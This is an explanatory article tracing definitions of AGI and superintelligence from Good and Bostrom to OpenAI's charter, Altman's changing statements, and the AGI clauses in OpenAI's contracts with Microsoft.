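# AGI and superintelligence in company statements: changing definitions and their consequences

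## Where the terms came from, and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a stronger term, which in its older technical sense means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Writers disagree about how wide the range of tasks must be, which people the system should be compared with, and how far it must surpass them. These disagreements matter in practice because several AI companies name AGI as their goal, and because contracts, forecasts and laws now depend on such terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the Turkish broadcaster TRT World that the differences between definitions hardly mattered while AGI was very far off, but that they become relevant as it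 gets closer.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to AGI and superintelligence

The idea is older than the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". Irving John Good was a mathematician who had served as chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The version of the passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving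 John Good's* ends just before that condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than his argument requires. If the rest of his reasoning holds, a machine that was better than every engineer at designing machines would set off the same intelligence explosion even if it were hopeless at law and poetry, but it would not meet his definition.

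The word "general" was added to "artificial intelligence" after the original term had taken on a narrower meaning. The scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 and founded the field hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence. What they and their successors built worked mostly in narrow domains, and funding collapsed more than once. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes how "AI" got a bad name in those years and how the research split into technical programmes with their own names, such as pattern recognition and data mining. People who still wanted to pursue the original goal needed a term that distinguished it from this narrower work.

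Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, gave an early definition of artificial general intelligence in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper he wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology that November. He argued that self-replicating factories and fully automated arms production would make a standoff between equal powers unstable. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" for which "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

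The military setting explains Gubrud's definition. He argued that people limit the scale of industry and armies because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. The definition therefore depends on whether a machine can replace a human brain in running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. The machine need not be conscious or have skills its job does not require. Gubrud also thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people from the start, because it would work without breaks and its makers could copy it without a twenty-year education.

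Few people used Gubrud's phrase at first. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, two AI researchers, revived it in the 2000s and published a book titled *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007. TRT World dates the term to that book, but Gubrud had used it ten years earlier. By the usual account, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, had suggested the name to Goertzel some years before the book came out. Legg has recalled that anyone who talked about general AI in those days was considered an eccentric at best.

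Goertzel and Pennachin offered their definition "loosely speaking". In the passage TRT World quotes, AGI means AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to deal with problems "they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Unlike Gubrud's definition, this one doesn't compare AI with people. It emphasizes learning, and a system could satisfy it while doing most things worse than a child.

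The standard definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom, who has worded it in more than one way. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and perform much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

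Bostrom's better-known wording comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he "tentatively" defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller). As in 1998, he left open how anyone might build one and whether it would have conscious experience.

Bostrom changed "the best human brains" in the earlier version to "humans" in the later one. Read literally, the later wording might include a machine that far surpasses ordinary people but only equals the leading specialists, though Bostrom probably did not intend this. In a lecture on the dangers of AI, Wilks (2019) quotes another of Bostrom's formulations, which again uses "the best current human minds" for comparison, now across "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks adds that Bostrom concedes that this version is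 vague.

### The choices behind a definition

These authors answered the same few questions differently, and often skipped some. The most obvious question is who belongs to the reference group, the people whose performance the machine has to match. Bostrom summarises surveys of researchers about machines able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A typical human cannot fly an airliner, so a very poor automatic pilot would meet that standard, though it would fall short of a typical airline pilot. Other authors compare the machine with the best living expert or, a far harder standard, with all of humanity working together.

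A definition also has to settle task scope, the set of tasks that count. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. Erler and Müller explain that Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence in such cases. Without that qualifier or some requirement of breadth, a definition would imply that superintelligence arrived in the 1990s.

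A threshold sets what share of the tasks the machine must do, and how well. Suppose the scope contains 1,000 tasks. A system that beats the reference group at 600 of them meets a threshold of "most" but not one of "virtually all". If it beats the group by only a little at 990 tasks, it meets "virtually all" but still does not "greatly exceed" the group. An average score can also hide failures at tasks people find easy if the system is brilliant at others. Researchers call this uneven profile jagged capabilities.

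Definitions also differ on whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks. One proposed benchmark, which TRT World takes from *The Economist*, is a machine that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A system with no physical body would fail that test, but it could qualify under the definition in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That definition counts only non-physical work, though it requires a system to do the vast majority of that work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

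Anyone checking whether a system meets a definition must choose between tests and work done in the world. A program may pass the bar examination and still be unable to take a client's case from the first meeting to the verdict. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned TRT World that a test score does not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. People who earn it can usually do a range of related things, and the machine may not be able to. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, relied on tests when he guessed that within five years AI would do well on any test people could devise. Some definitions use economic effects instead of ability. METR cites one that sets the threshold at ten per cent growth in world output. Growth is easier to observe than intelligence, but it depends on many other things. A very able system would produce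 no growth if regulators kept it off the market.

The degree of autonomy matters because much current use of AI is joint work between a person and the system. One system might draft an excellent legal brief with a lawyer correcting it after each paragraph, while another might work alone from the case file for several days and deliver a finished brief. Even if the briefs are equally good, only the second system could replace the lawyer.

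A capable system can still be unreliable or expensive. Definitions tend to leave out reliability and cost, perhaps because a capable machine seems bound to be dependable and cheap. If a system completes each step of a job correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Cost matters too, because a shop won't pay $5,000 a month for a machine to balance its accounts when a bookkeeper charges $500, even if the machine can do the work.

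Finally, somebody has to declare that the threshold has been crossed. If a company has promised to share its technology with a partner until AGI arrives, and the company makes the declaration, it can choose the timing that suits it. Outside experts with the same evidence might conclude that AGI has not yet arrived. Bostrom told TRT World that, in practical terms, AGI might be the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chooses to end its contractual obligations to Microsoft.

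An operational definition states the measurement by which anyone could decide whether a system meets it. Good, Gubrud, Goertzel and Pennachin, and Bostrom did not offer one, and they had little need to for their purposes. Good wanted to explore what would follow if such a machine existed, and Gubrud was warning about an arms race. Neither argument depends on the exact day a system qualifies, though a contract might.

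### Ambiguous, vague and shifting terms

Critics of "AGI" often call the word vague when they mean something else. There are three separate faults, and they need different remedies.

When a term has several meanings, people can appear to agree when they don't. Suppose two directors of a firm both announce AGI for next year. One means a program that passes every professional examination, and the other means a program that can replace the firm's entire office staff, so they are predicting different events. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) observe that writers often use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. Their own attempt to clarify the terms adds another meaning, because they include the power to improve its own architecture in the definition of "ultraintelligence", whereas Good argued that a similar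 power followed from his definition.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases even after one meaning has been chosen. If the imaginary firm defines AGI as a program that does "nearly all" office tasks as well as a trained clerk, a program that does 99 out of 100 tasks clearly qualifies, and one that does 50 clearly does not. At 88, the directors may agree on every fact about the program and still be unable to settle whether it is AGI, and further testing will not help them.

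A term shifts if a speaker changes its meaning over time. For example, a firm might promise AGI in its first year, meaning a program that can do any desk job, and announce three years later that it has kept the promise, now meaning a program that answers customers' letters. Each statement may be clear on its own, so only someone who compares them will notice the shift. A whole community can also shift a term. Bostrom quotes John McCarthy, the main organiser of the Dartmouth meeting, as saying that people stop calling a thing AI once it works. Bostrom's example is equation-solving software.

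Ambiguity can be resolved by stating which meaning is intended. Vagueness requires a cut-off, say 95 tasks out of 100, which will be somewhat arbitrary. The only protection against shifting definitions is to keep each statement together with its date and the definition then in force. Removing vagueness can itself shift a definition, since a firm that replaces "nearly all" with "at least 80 out of 100" may have lowered the standard. Revising a definition is acceptable if the author says so openly, but it becomes a problem when a promise made under the old definition seems to come true under the new one.

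The table compares Gubrud's and Bostrom's definitions with the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Not stated" marks a choice the definition leaves to the reader.

| Choice | Gubrud, 1997 (AGI) | Bostrom, 2014 (superintelligence) | OpenAI, 2018 (AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | The human brain | "Humans", which ones not stated | "Humans", which ones not stated |
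| Task scope | Industrial and military operations | Domains of interest | Economically valuable work |
| Threshold | Rivals or surpasses the brain in complexity and speed; usable in essentially any phase | Greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains | Outperforms people at most of the work |
| Mental or physical | The brain's part in physical operations | Mental only | Not stated |
| Tests or work | Use in actual operations | Not stated | Work, with no measure named |
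| Autonomy | Takes the place of a human mind; degree not stated | Not stated | High |
| Cost and reliability | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who decides | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

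## AGI as better than people at most paid work: OpenAI's definition and its changes

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published its definition of AGI in April 2018 in its charter, a short statement of principles. The charter says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the definition of AGI that appears most often in news reports. It compares machines with workers, much as Gubrud had done for factories and armies, whereas Good and Bostrom had compared them with human minds. Whether a system meets the definition depends on how one reads its words, so it is harder to check against the figures governments already collect on jobs and wages than it looks.

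### The words of the charter

"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that waits for its next instruction, but it doesn't specify how long a system has to work alone or who may set its goals. In his blog essay *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagined a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. The agent would need a lot of supervision and would be surprisingly bad at some things. Employers might still pay for a million of them. Whether such an agent is highly autonomous depends on whether one compares it with a chatbot or with the engineer.

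Because the charter says "systems", in the plural, a thousand separate programs could together satisfy it, even if each was unbeatable in one occupation and useless in the other 999. Few people would call any of those programs generally intelligent. When Time quoted the definition in January 2025, it printed "a highly autonomous system", in the singular, and added that the key to AGI is generality. That standard is stricter because one system has to do all the work. OpenAI may well have intended this, but the charter does not require it.

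"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Suppose a translation program produces a hundred pages in the time a translator needs for one, but makes a few more mistakes on each page. The program would outperform the translator for a manufacturer with 10,000 pages of manuals, but not for a publisher of poetry.

The charter also doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform. Almost seven years later, in a Bloomberg interview reported in Keegan's *Altman* (2025), Altman was still wondering whether AGI has to do what the best people in a field can do or what someone at the 98th percentile can do, and said he had no "deep, precise answers" yet. The comparison also depends on whether the humans may use AI, as workers now do. If they may use every AI product on the market, the standard rises with each new release. Otherwise, the systems are being compared with people who work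 without AI, whom fewer and fewer firms employ.

"Economically valuable work" is broader than paid work, since a parent who looks after a child at home does valuable work without a wage. Anyone trying to measure it will probably still use paid work. The phrase also includes physical labour, such as plumbing and nursing. In that respect the charter sets a harder test than METR's definition, which counts only non-physical work.

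### How to count "most"

"Most" needs a unit of measurement, which the charter doesn't specify. In a hypothetical economy with 100 tasks, 60 are desk tasks that together pay $40bn a year in wages, and 40 are physical tasks that pay $60bn. Tasks of the same kind pay the same amount, so each desk task pays about $0.67bn and each physical task $1.5bn. AI systems outperform people at 55 of the desk tasks and none of the physical ones.

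| Unit | Calculation | AI's share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 55 ÷ 100 | 55% | Yes |
| All wages | $36.7bn ÷ $100bn | about 37% | No |
| Desk tasks only | 55 ÷ 60 | about 92% | Yes |

Two economists could agree on what these systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, if one counted tasks and the other counted wages. Desk work alone could not meet the definition by wages, because all 60 desk tasks together earn only 40% of the total. The systems would have to do nine physical tasks as well as the 55 desk tasks they already do to account for more than half of wages. But if desk workers earned the $60bn and physical workers the $40bn, the same 55 tasks would account for $55bn of the $100bn in wages, and the systems would meet the definition by wages as well as by tasks without any change in what they can do.

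Even a clear majority may not settle it. Some readers take "most" to mean anything over half, and others would feel cheated by 55%.

The value of work also changes once machines can do it. Suppose that competition cuts the price of the 55 automated tasks to a tenth of what it was. Those tasks are then worth about $3.7bn and all the work in the economy is worth $67bn, so the AI systems' share by value falls from 37% to about 5%, although they can still do everything they could before. At current prices, successful automation would therefore move AI systems further from counting as AGI. Fixing the list of tasks and their prices at some date, such as 2018, would avoid this, but OpenAI did not specify a date. A very early date would also give odd results. Most people did farm work in 1800, and machines now outperform people at much of it, so farm machinery would count towards AGI.

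The definition is still useful. Every way of counting gave the same answer in 2018, when AI systems beat people at very few tasks, and would do so again if they beat people at every task in the economy. The choice of unit matters between those extremes, where a company making progress will spend its time.

### What OpenAI has meant by AGI since 2018

OpenAI has never withdrawn the charter's definition, and a copy of the charter from June 2026 still includes it. But the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have also used "AGI" in several other ways. Statements on the company's own pages deserve more weight than remarks in interviews, where people speak loosely, though most of the changes after 2023 come from Altman speaking or writing under his own name.

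The wording varied from the start. Little more than a week after the charter appeared, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a US House committee that the company's goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity. This goal is broader than the charter's, because an AI system can be powerful without being general or autonomous. In the press, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the charter's definition and then explained more simply that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people.

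Five years later OpenAI was using almost the same paraphrase itself. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the mission statement explains AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and an April 2024 copy of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the same words. This wording omits the 2018 definition's comparison with workers and its requirement of autonomy. A program that answered any question better than an expert, but acted only when asked, could meet the 2023 definition and fail the 2018 one. A workforce of reliable but unimaginative robots might meet only the 2018 definition. The newer definition is therefore easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. It is also less clear overall, because there are no published statistics on general smartness.

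Altman has also pointed out that the public's standard for AGI rises as AI improves. In a joint interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, he said that ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI ten years earlier, The Decoder reported. He is probably right about how people in 2013 would have reacted, but OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and ChatGPT did not do that at the time of the interview.

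In July 2024 OpenAI adopted an internal scale with five levels. The first level is chatbots, which can converse. The second is "reasoners", which can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. The third is agents, which can act on a user's behalf, and the fourth is "innovators", which can help to invent things. At the fifth level, an AI system can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence belonged on this scale, since OpenAI had described it as more intelligent than all humans put together. The article also compared the scale with Google DeepMind's, which grades how well a system performs across many tasks and has no level for running an organisation.

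The scale does not specify which level is AGI. If it is the fifth, the standard rose, because a system could beat people at most individual jobs and still be unable to coordinate a company. The standard may have fallen if AGI means the third level, since an agent can act for its user without being better than people at most work. Altman presented this openness as an advantage. In the Bloomberg interview of January 2025, which PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* also reports, he said that for each of the five levels one could find people who would call it AGI. He hoped the levels would give a more specific idea of progress than the question of whether a system is AGI. The levels describe different abilities, but no one can use them to determine whether the condition in the mission statement has been fulfilled.

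Altman had meanwhile begun to predict smaller effects from AGI. Tangermann reported that at the World Economic Forum in January 2024, Altman said human-level AI would change the world and jobs "much less than we all think". That December, he told the *New York Times* DealBook Summit that AGI would come sooner than most people expect and would "matter much less". McKay, in *OpenAI's Altman*, adds that he still expected it to drive economic growth but have less immediate effect on society. Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* called this a flip-flop, because OpenAI had warned in 2023 that AGI would bring a serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption.

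Altman did not offer a new definition on either occasion, but his prediction is hard to reconcile with the old one. Machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work could matter little for a while if they were expensive, if regulators held them back, or if firms were slow to reorganise. Otherwise, the forecast makes sense only if "AGI" now refers to something weaker. According to Beebom, some analysts suspected that Altman was playing AGI down because of its role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

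In January 2025, Altman made two statements, published within a day or so of each other, that are hard to reconcile. In his blog post *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and that it was beginning to aim for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". In the Bloomberg interview, he called AGI "a very sloppy term". It is odd to be confident about building something so loosely defined, unless "traditionally" refers to a definite meaning. If he meant the charter's definition, he was making an enormous claim, but a much smaller one if he meant whatever would have amazed people ten years earlier. He did not say which he meant, so his announcement left unclear what OpenAI was confident it could build.

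Altman said in the interview that if one could hire an AI as a remote employee and it turned out to be a great software engineer, many people would call that "AGI-ish". This bar is much lower than the charter's. In the invented economy above, software engineering would be one desk task out of 60, worth less than 1% of all wages. In the words Keegan's article quotes, Altman said he did not know exactly where the goalposts were. The article presents this as an admission that he had moved them, which overstates what he said. Despite his uncertainty, he predicted that AGI would arrive during Donald Trump's new term as president.

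Altman said that a new OpenAI model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The organisers considered 85% a pass, and PYMNTS ran the headline that the model "Passes AGI Threshold". The result showed that the model was good at a kind of abstract reasoning, but it was very weak evidence about whether the model met the charter's definition, because hardly any paid work consists of solving such puzzles. Two weeks later, as Fortune (2025) reported, fans had convinced themselves that OpenAI had already built AGI, and Altman told them to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

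In February Altman published his own definition in *Three Observations*. He called AGI a "weakly defined term" but wrote that "generally speaking" OpenAI means "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This is the clearest weakening of the definition in the record. It replaces "outperform" with "at human level" and most of the economy with "many fields", and it drops the requirement of high autonomy. A system that equalled people in 30 of the 100 invented tasks would arguably qualify. Altman added a footnote to stop journalists from reading the new wording as a change to OpenAI's definitions with Microsoft, so he knew that a definition in an essay could have consequences elsewhere.

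By June he was questioning whether a definition was worth having. He told a conference held by the data company Snowflake that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", because people define it differently and even the same person often gives different definitions (AI Magazine, 2025). He considered whether someone declares "AGI victory" in 2026 or 2028 much less important than continued progress along what he called a "shockingly smooth exponential" (AI Magazine, 2025).

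In August, after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, CNBC asked Altman whether it brought the world closer to AGI. "I think it's not a super useful term," he replied, in an interview reprinted by Newsio (2025). Fortune (2025) described a general retreat in the industry from talk of AGI. According to Enlightened Spectator, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Fortune that calling the term useless was a way for OpenAI to "steer clear of regulation" while it continued to build more powerful models. Tegmark may be right about the motive, but AGI does have competing definitions, as Altman complained.

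Altman continued to use the term "AGI" after calling it unhelpful. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* reports him as saying that GPT-5 falls short of AGI because it cannot learn continually, meaning that it cannot keep improving from experience after its release. The charter does not mention continual learning, so the standard seems to have become stricter. One could argue that the old definition already implies this condition, since an employee who forgot every morning what she had learned the day before would struggle in most jobs, and a system with the same limitation might never outperform people at most work. But a future system that did so without continual learning would qualify as AGI under the charter and fail Altman's test.

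In October, Altman told the newsletter The Rundown AI that for him AGI is "when it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to technova234's *From AI workslop to AGI run billion dollar companies* (2025). This restored the charter's 2018 standard but left out the requirement that systems be "highly autonomous". In the same interview he called the concept fuzzy and said that he, like most people, has more than one definition, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI*. He also described a bet among his friends about when the first billion-dollar company with no human staff would appear. Such a company would belong at the fifth level of OpenAI's scale, and Altman expected the first to be years away.

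In December 2025 Altman placed AGI both in the future and in the past. The subtitle of OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), which he wrote for the company's anniversary, refers to "the path toward AGI", which suggests that AGI is still ahead. He also wrote there that OpenAI has an AI that does better than most of the smartest people in the hardest intellectual competitions, and that the company is almost certain to build superintelligence within ten more years. The same month he said that AGI "went whooshing by", which Windows Central took to mean that AGI might already have arrived, and he proposed moving on to a definition of superintelligence. If AGI had gone by, some existing system must have met the definition, but four months earlier he had said that GPT-5 did not. It seems much more likely that the standard had been lowered than that a later model had met the definition without an announcement.

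In February 2026 Altman described a claim that OpenAI had more or less built AGI as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Such a statement can't be tested, so what would count as AGI remained as unclear as ever. OpenAI's mission did not change. In a talk that month, the company's chief futurist, who had spent the previous year as its head of mission alignment, described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

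On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published its most formal restatement of its principles since the charter. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) lists five, from democratisation to adaptability, and repeats the mission without explaining what AGI is. The charter mentions AGI twelve times and the new document twice. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the change as a move from fears about a future AGI to present questions of power. Altman also writes of "superintelligence" and says that OpenAI wants to spread "truly general AI" as widely as it can, but he does not say how truly general AI differs from AGI. He promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. OpenAI could reply that the definition has not changed, since the charter is still on its website. But someone who reads only the new document cannot tell whether the mission concerns a system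 that already exists.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed that the company's GPT-6 Astra model was AGI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler found it interesting that Brockman and Altman were both already trying to frame the moment in hindsight.

### Whether continuous progress explains the changes

OpenAI explains some of this in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a page from March 2025. It says it "used to view" the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On the old view, the only way to prepare was to treat present systems with more caution than they seemed to need. For example, OpenAI at first held back the language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses. Now it thinks the way to make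 the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from what happens. If the new view is right, it was always a mistake to ask what day AGI will arrive, and a loose definition does little harm.

The charter gives this history some support, because its promise to assist a rival that "comes close to building AGI before we do" treats AGI as something that one project finishes first. But the charter also says that OpenAI expected AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI. By 2023 OpenAI had fully adopted the newer view. *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and favors a gradual transition over a sudden one. An essay that OpenAI published in September 2026 dates the company's acceptance that greater scale brings consistent returns to about 2017. The Decoder nevertheless reported the 2025 page as a significant revision.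 OpenAI may well have changed its mind, but if so, it did so at least two years before it announced the change. A belief that it already held in 2023 cannot by itself explain why its chief executive gave AGI several new meanings between 2024 and 2026.

Gradual progress is also a poor reason to leave the threshold for AGI undefined. Children grow up gradually, so lawmakers have to choose a voting age. If AI improves a little every month, people will disagree for years about whether AGI has arrived unless someone has stated the threshold beforehand. A vague definition would be enough if AI went from solving toy problems to world-changing ones overnight, because everyone would notice.

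The argument is stronger as a defence of Altman's claim that AGI will matter less than people think. If capability rises smoothly, a system just past the threshold is barely more capable than one just before it, so crossing the threshold need not change anything dramatically. Even "went whooshing by" is consistent with this. But the changes leading up to the threshold could still be large, and Altman himself kept talking about arrival, predicting AGI within a presidential term and superintelligence within ten years.

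MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticizes OpenAI's idea of continuous progress. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opposes the race to build superintelligence, and the article gives the view of one staff member. It explains that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend one would have extrapolated from past data. OpenAI doesn't seem to mean this, because its page predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's world than today's does from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. The author thinks this prediction relies on new processes, such as AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI also can't mean "slow and gradual" if it expects centuries of change in so short a time. The article adds that being able to predict that the situation "will be insane" would not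 make it safer.

OpenAI could reply that rapid change and continuous progress are compatible, since an exponential curve is smooth however steep it becomes, and that the page dates only the start of the transformation. The objection about safety is harder to answer, because learning from each release requires enough time before the next one. In a 2023 post, OpenAI acknowledged that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, but said it expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly".

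## Contracts and promises that take effect at AGI

In a footnote to *Three Observations*, Altman kept his new wording separate from the definitions OpenAI had agreed on with Microsoft. He had a practical reason to do so. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI had also promised in its charter to stop competing if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first. In 2024 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, asked a court to rule that the company had already built AGI and was wrongly licensing it to Microsoft.

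### The 2019 agreement with Microsoft

AGI probably entered the contract because OpenAI needed money but did not want to sell the technology it was founded to give to humanity. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and by August 2018 it had drawn up terms for a partnership that would take investors' money but put the mission ahead of profit. The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), quotes the term sheet's warning that investors should think of their money as a donation, because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

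Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", a phrase the programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlights in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Because the licence excluded AGI, OpenAI could raise money from Microsoft and still promise AGI to everyone.

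Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost. Willison writes that AGI would have made its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void". GeekWire describes a smaller loss. It reports that a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. OpenAI's wording fits GeekWire's account better. A footnote in Musk's August 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reprints, quotes a statement on OpenAI's website that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". If the licence covered only pre-AGI technology, Microsoft would have kept the older models but received nothing better. That would still have been a serious loss, because models go out of date within a year or two.

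The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The charter's definition is the same except that it says "systems", so the contract seems stricter, requiring a single system rather than many specialised ones. Both are equally unclear about how to count "most" work. In the invented economy of the previous section, OpenAI could have declared AGI by counting tasks, and Microsoft could have objected by counting wages.

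The companies dealt with this by leaving it to OpenAI's nonprofit board to determine when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft, which had the most to lose from such a declaration, had no seat on the board, but it did help choose directors. After the board fired Altman in November 2023, he discussed possible new members with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott. In text messages quoted by GeekWire, Nadella answered "No" to one name and Scott gave another a "Strong strong no". Nobody in the messages mentions AGI, and Musk's lawyers chose the documents to support his case.

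### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that a later agreement between the companies, from 2023, contained a financial test for AGI. According to documents OpenAI had given to investors, it would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. That figure is a total over many years, though people often repeat it as if it were an annual target.

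Profit is a strange measure of intelligence. If OpenAI built a program that earned $10 billion a year in profit by choosing which advertisement to show each person online, it would reach $100 billion after ten years, even if it could do nothing else. A system that could do every job in the economy would be AGI by almost any other definition, but it would earn no profit if OpenAI gave it away.

The strength of this objection depends on the test's exact wording. "Only when" makes the profits necessary, but a system might have to meet other conditions too. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work. If so, the advertising program would fail, because it does only one kind of work. Willison asks whether AGI had become "whenever" OpenAI's systems could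 earn $100 billion. That would make the profits sufficient by themselves, which the published wording does not support.

The free system could also qualify under the words "ability to generate", because it could presumably have earned $100 billion if OpenAI had charged for it. But this reading loses the main advantage of a financial test, which is that accountants can check what a company has earned. They would instead have to rely on a forecast of what the product could earn, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had strong reasons to make different forecasts.

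If the test does mean profits already earned, both companies might have preferred it to the charter's definition because a judge can read audited accounts without first deciding what intelligence is. The amount was also the most that the earliest investors could ever receive, so OpenAI could not take away Microsoft's rights until its technology had earned enough to pay those investors in full. The test makes more sense as protection for an investment than as a definition of AGI. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in 2019 that OpenAI's cap on profits was "larger than 90% of public companies" and so hardly a constraint, according to GeekWire. An AGI condition set at the level of such a cap would have taken a long time to meet.

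The Decoder reported that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it then made $20 billion a year, it would reach $100 billion in total profit only at the end of 2033. OpenAI could also delay that date by spending more, since its 2018 term sheet let it put all its cash into research. The Decoder also cited a source who told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that is right, Microsoft would have lost much less from an early declaration of AGI than OpenAI's website implied.

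Fortune (2025) reported that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. That worry would be odd if the contract required OpenAI to have already earned $100 billion. It makes more sense if OpenAI only had to judge that its systems could earn that much.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

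On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). GeekWire overstates the panel's power by writing that it would make the declaration itself. The panel could reject a premature claim by OpenAI, but it couldn't act without a claim. The announcement does not specify who would choose the experts, how many there would be or what evidence they would consider. If the panel used the 2019 definition, its experts could disagree, as anyone else could, about whether to count tasks or wages.

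Under the new agreement, Microsoft would also lose less if it misjudged when AGI would arrive. The agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, and for the first time these rights expressly included models made after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to declare AGI, while Microsoft stood to gain if the panel rejected the declaration.

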